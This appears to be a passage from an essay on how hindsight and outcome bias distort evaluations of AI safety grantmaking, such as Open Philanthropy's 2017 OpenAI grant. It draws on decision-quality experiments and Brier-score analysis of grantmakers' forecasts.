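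In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated the first experiment with a larger sample of 692 people recruited online, and registered their plans in advance. Each participant read only one version of the heart case. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death, a larger gap than Baron and Hershey had found for this case. The researchers warned that the two gaps are hard to compare because the original students had read both versions and could remember their earlier answers. The replication covered only one scenario.

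Most of the new participants thought outcomes *should* affect their ratings, unlike the students Baron and Hershey had asked. Only 44 thought outcomes should not matter, and even they gave higher ratings after a success. Some of the others may have meant something different by a good decision. The experiments are still strong evidence that knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision, even when they try to ignore it.

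People who write retrospectives on AI safety almost always know how the decisions turned out, which makes it hard to imagine how the choices looked beforehand. A critic may see the 2017 grant to OpenAI as obviously reckless because of what OpenAI became. Knowing that MATS grew large, a defender may see the decision to support a few Stanford students as obviously wise.

Baron and Hershey accepted that outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. If an observer does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision. People who face many similar choices can also learn from the outcomes how likely success is. Both points apply to AI safety. Outsiders do not know everything that OpenAI's leaders told Karnofsky in 2017, so they can reasonably treat later events as some evidence that he trusted them too much, though this evidence is weaker than it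 feels.

### What evidence about judgment would look like

Better evidence of judgment would show what people knew and how they reasoned before they knew the outcome. Baron and Hershey suggested reviewing bad outcomes from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. Good outcomes need the same review, or a reviewer will miss careless decisions that happened to work.

A reviewer of the OpenAI grant would want to see the internal case for it, the objections staff raised, the alternatives they considered and their estimate of the worst plausible result. Critics' objections from the time would be more informative than their later ones, because hindsight cannot have shaped them.

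Open Philanthropy has made such a review harder in some respects. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He also accepted some conflicts of interest and some risk of an echo chamber, because excluding friends would have meant losing the advisers he valued most. Staff were supposed to limit these risks by telling decision-makers about their connections, looking for the best counter-arguments and consulting colleagues who had no such ties. In August 2017 the foundation stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with its partners, so outsiders can no longer easily check whether staff disclose their connections.

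A critic may consider Open Philanthropy's closeness to OpenAI bad judgment in itself, and a defender can reply that it was part of a deliberate policy. A reviewer with access to the files could at least check whether staff followed their own precautions.

Forecasts are the most measurable evidence. Open Philanthropy's staff often attach predictions to a grant, such as a 70% chance that the organisation will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and had scored 743 as true or false.

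He used the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, a modest improvement, and close to the 0.21 that untrained volunteers had achieved in a well-known forecasting tournament with different questions.

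The staff's probabilities were mostly about right, in that events they considered 30% likely happened roughly 30% of the time. The exception was events they considered more than 90% likely, which happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of these. They were weakest at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto noted that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and that doing better might take more time than it was worth.

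These scores may overstate the forecasters' accuracy, because the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. The forecasts also covered all the foundation's causes, and many were about whether a group would hire someone or earn a renewal. A grantmaker could predict such things correctly and still be wrong about whether the group made AI safer. GiveWell, which recommends charities, has begun a similar exercise with 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023.

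Scoring predictions works less well for the questions that matter most. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at old forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vague to score and that the outcomes of others could be hard to determine. About half of Open Philanthropy's predictions covered two years or less. A grantmaker's view in 2016 of how AI would go by 2040 may have mattered more than any of them, but nobody can score it yet.

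Undramatic decisions are easier to judge without hindsight, because few people remember what became of a $30,000 grant from 2019, while every potential reviewer knows how OpenAI turned out. The Long-Term Future Fund published its reasons when it made its grants that April, and some readers criticised them harshly in the comments. A panel could read those reasons and rate each decision before looking at Sempere's private assessments of which grants had worked. The panel would sometimes have too little information, since Sempere found part of the reasoning opaque and suspected that the fund's managers knew things they had not published.
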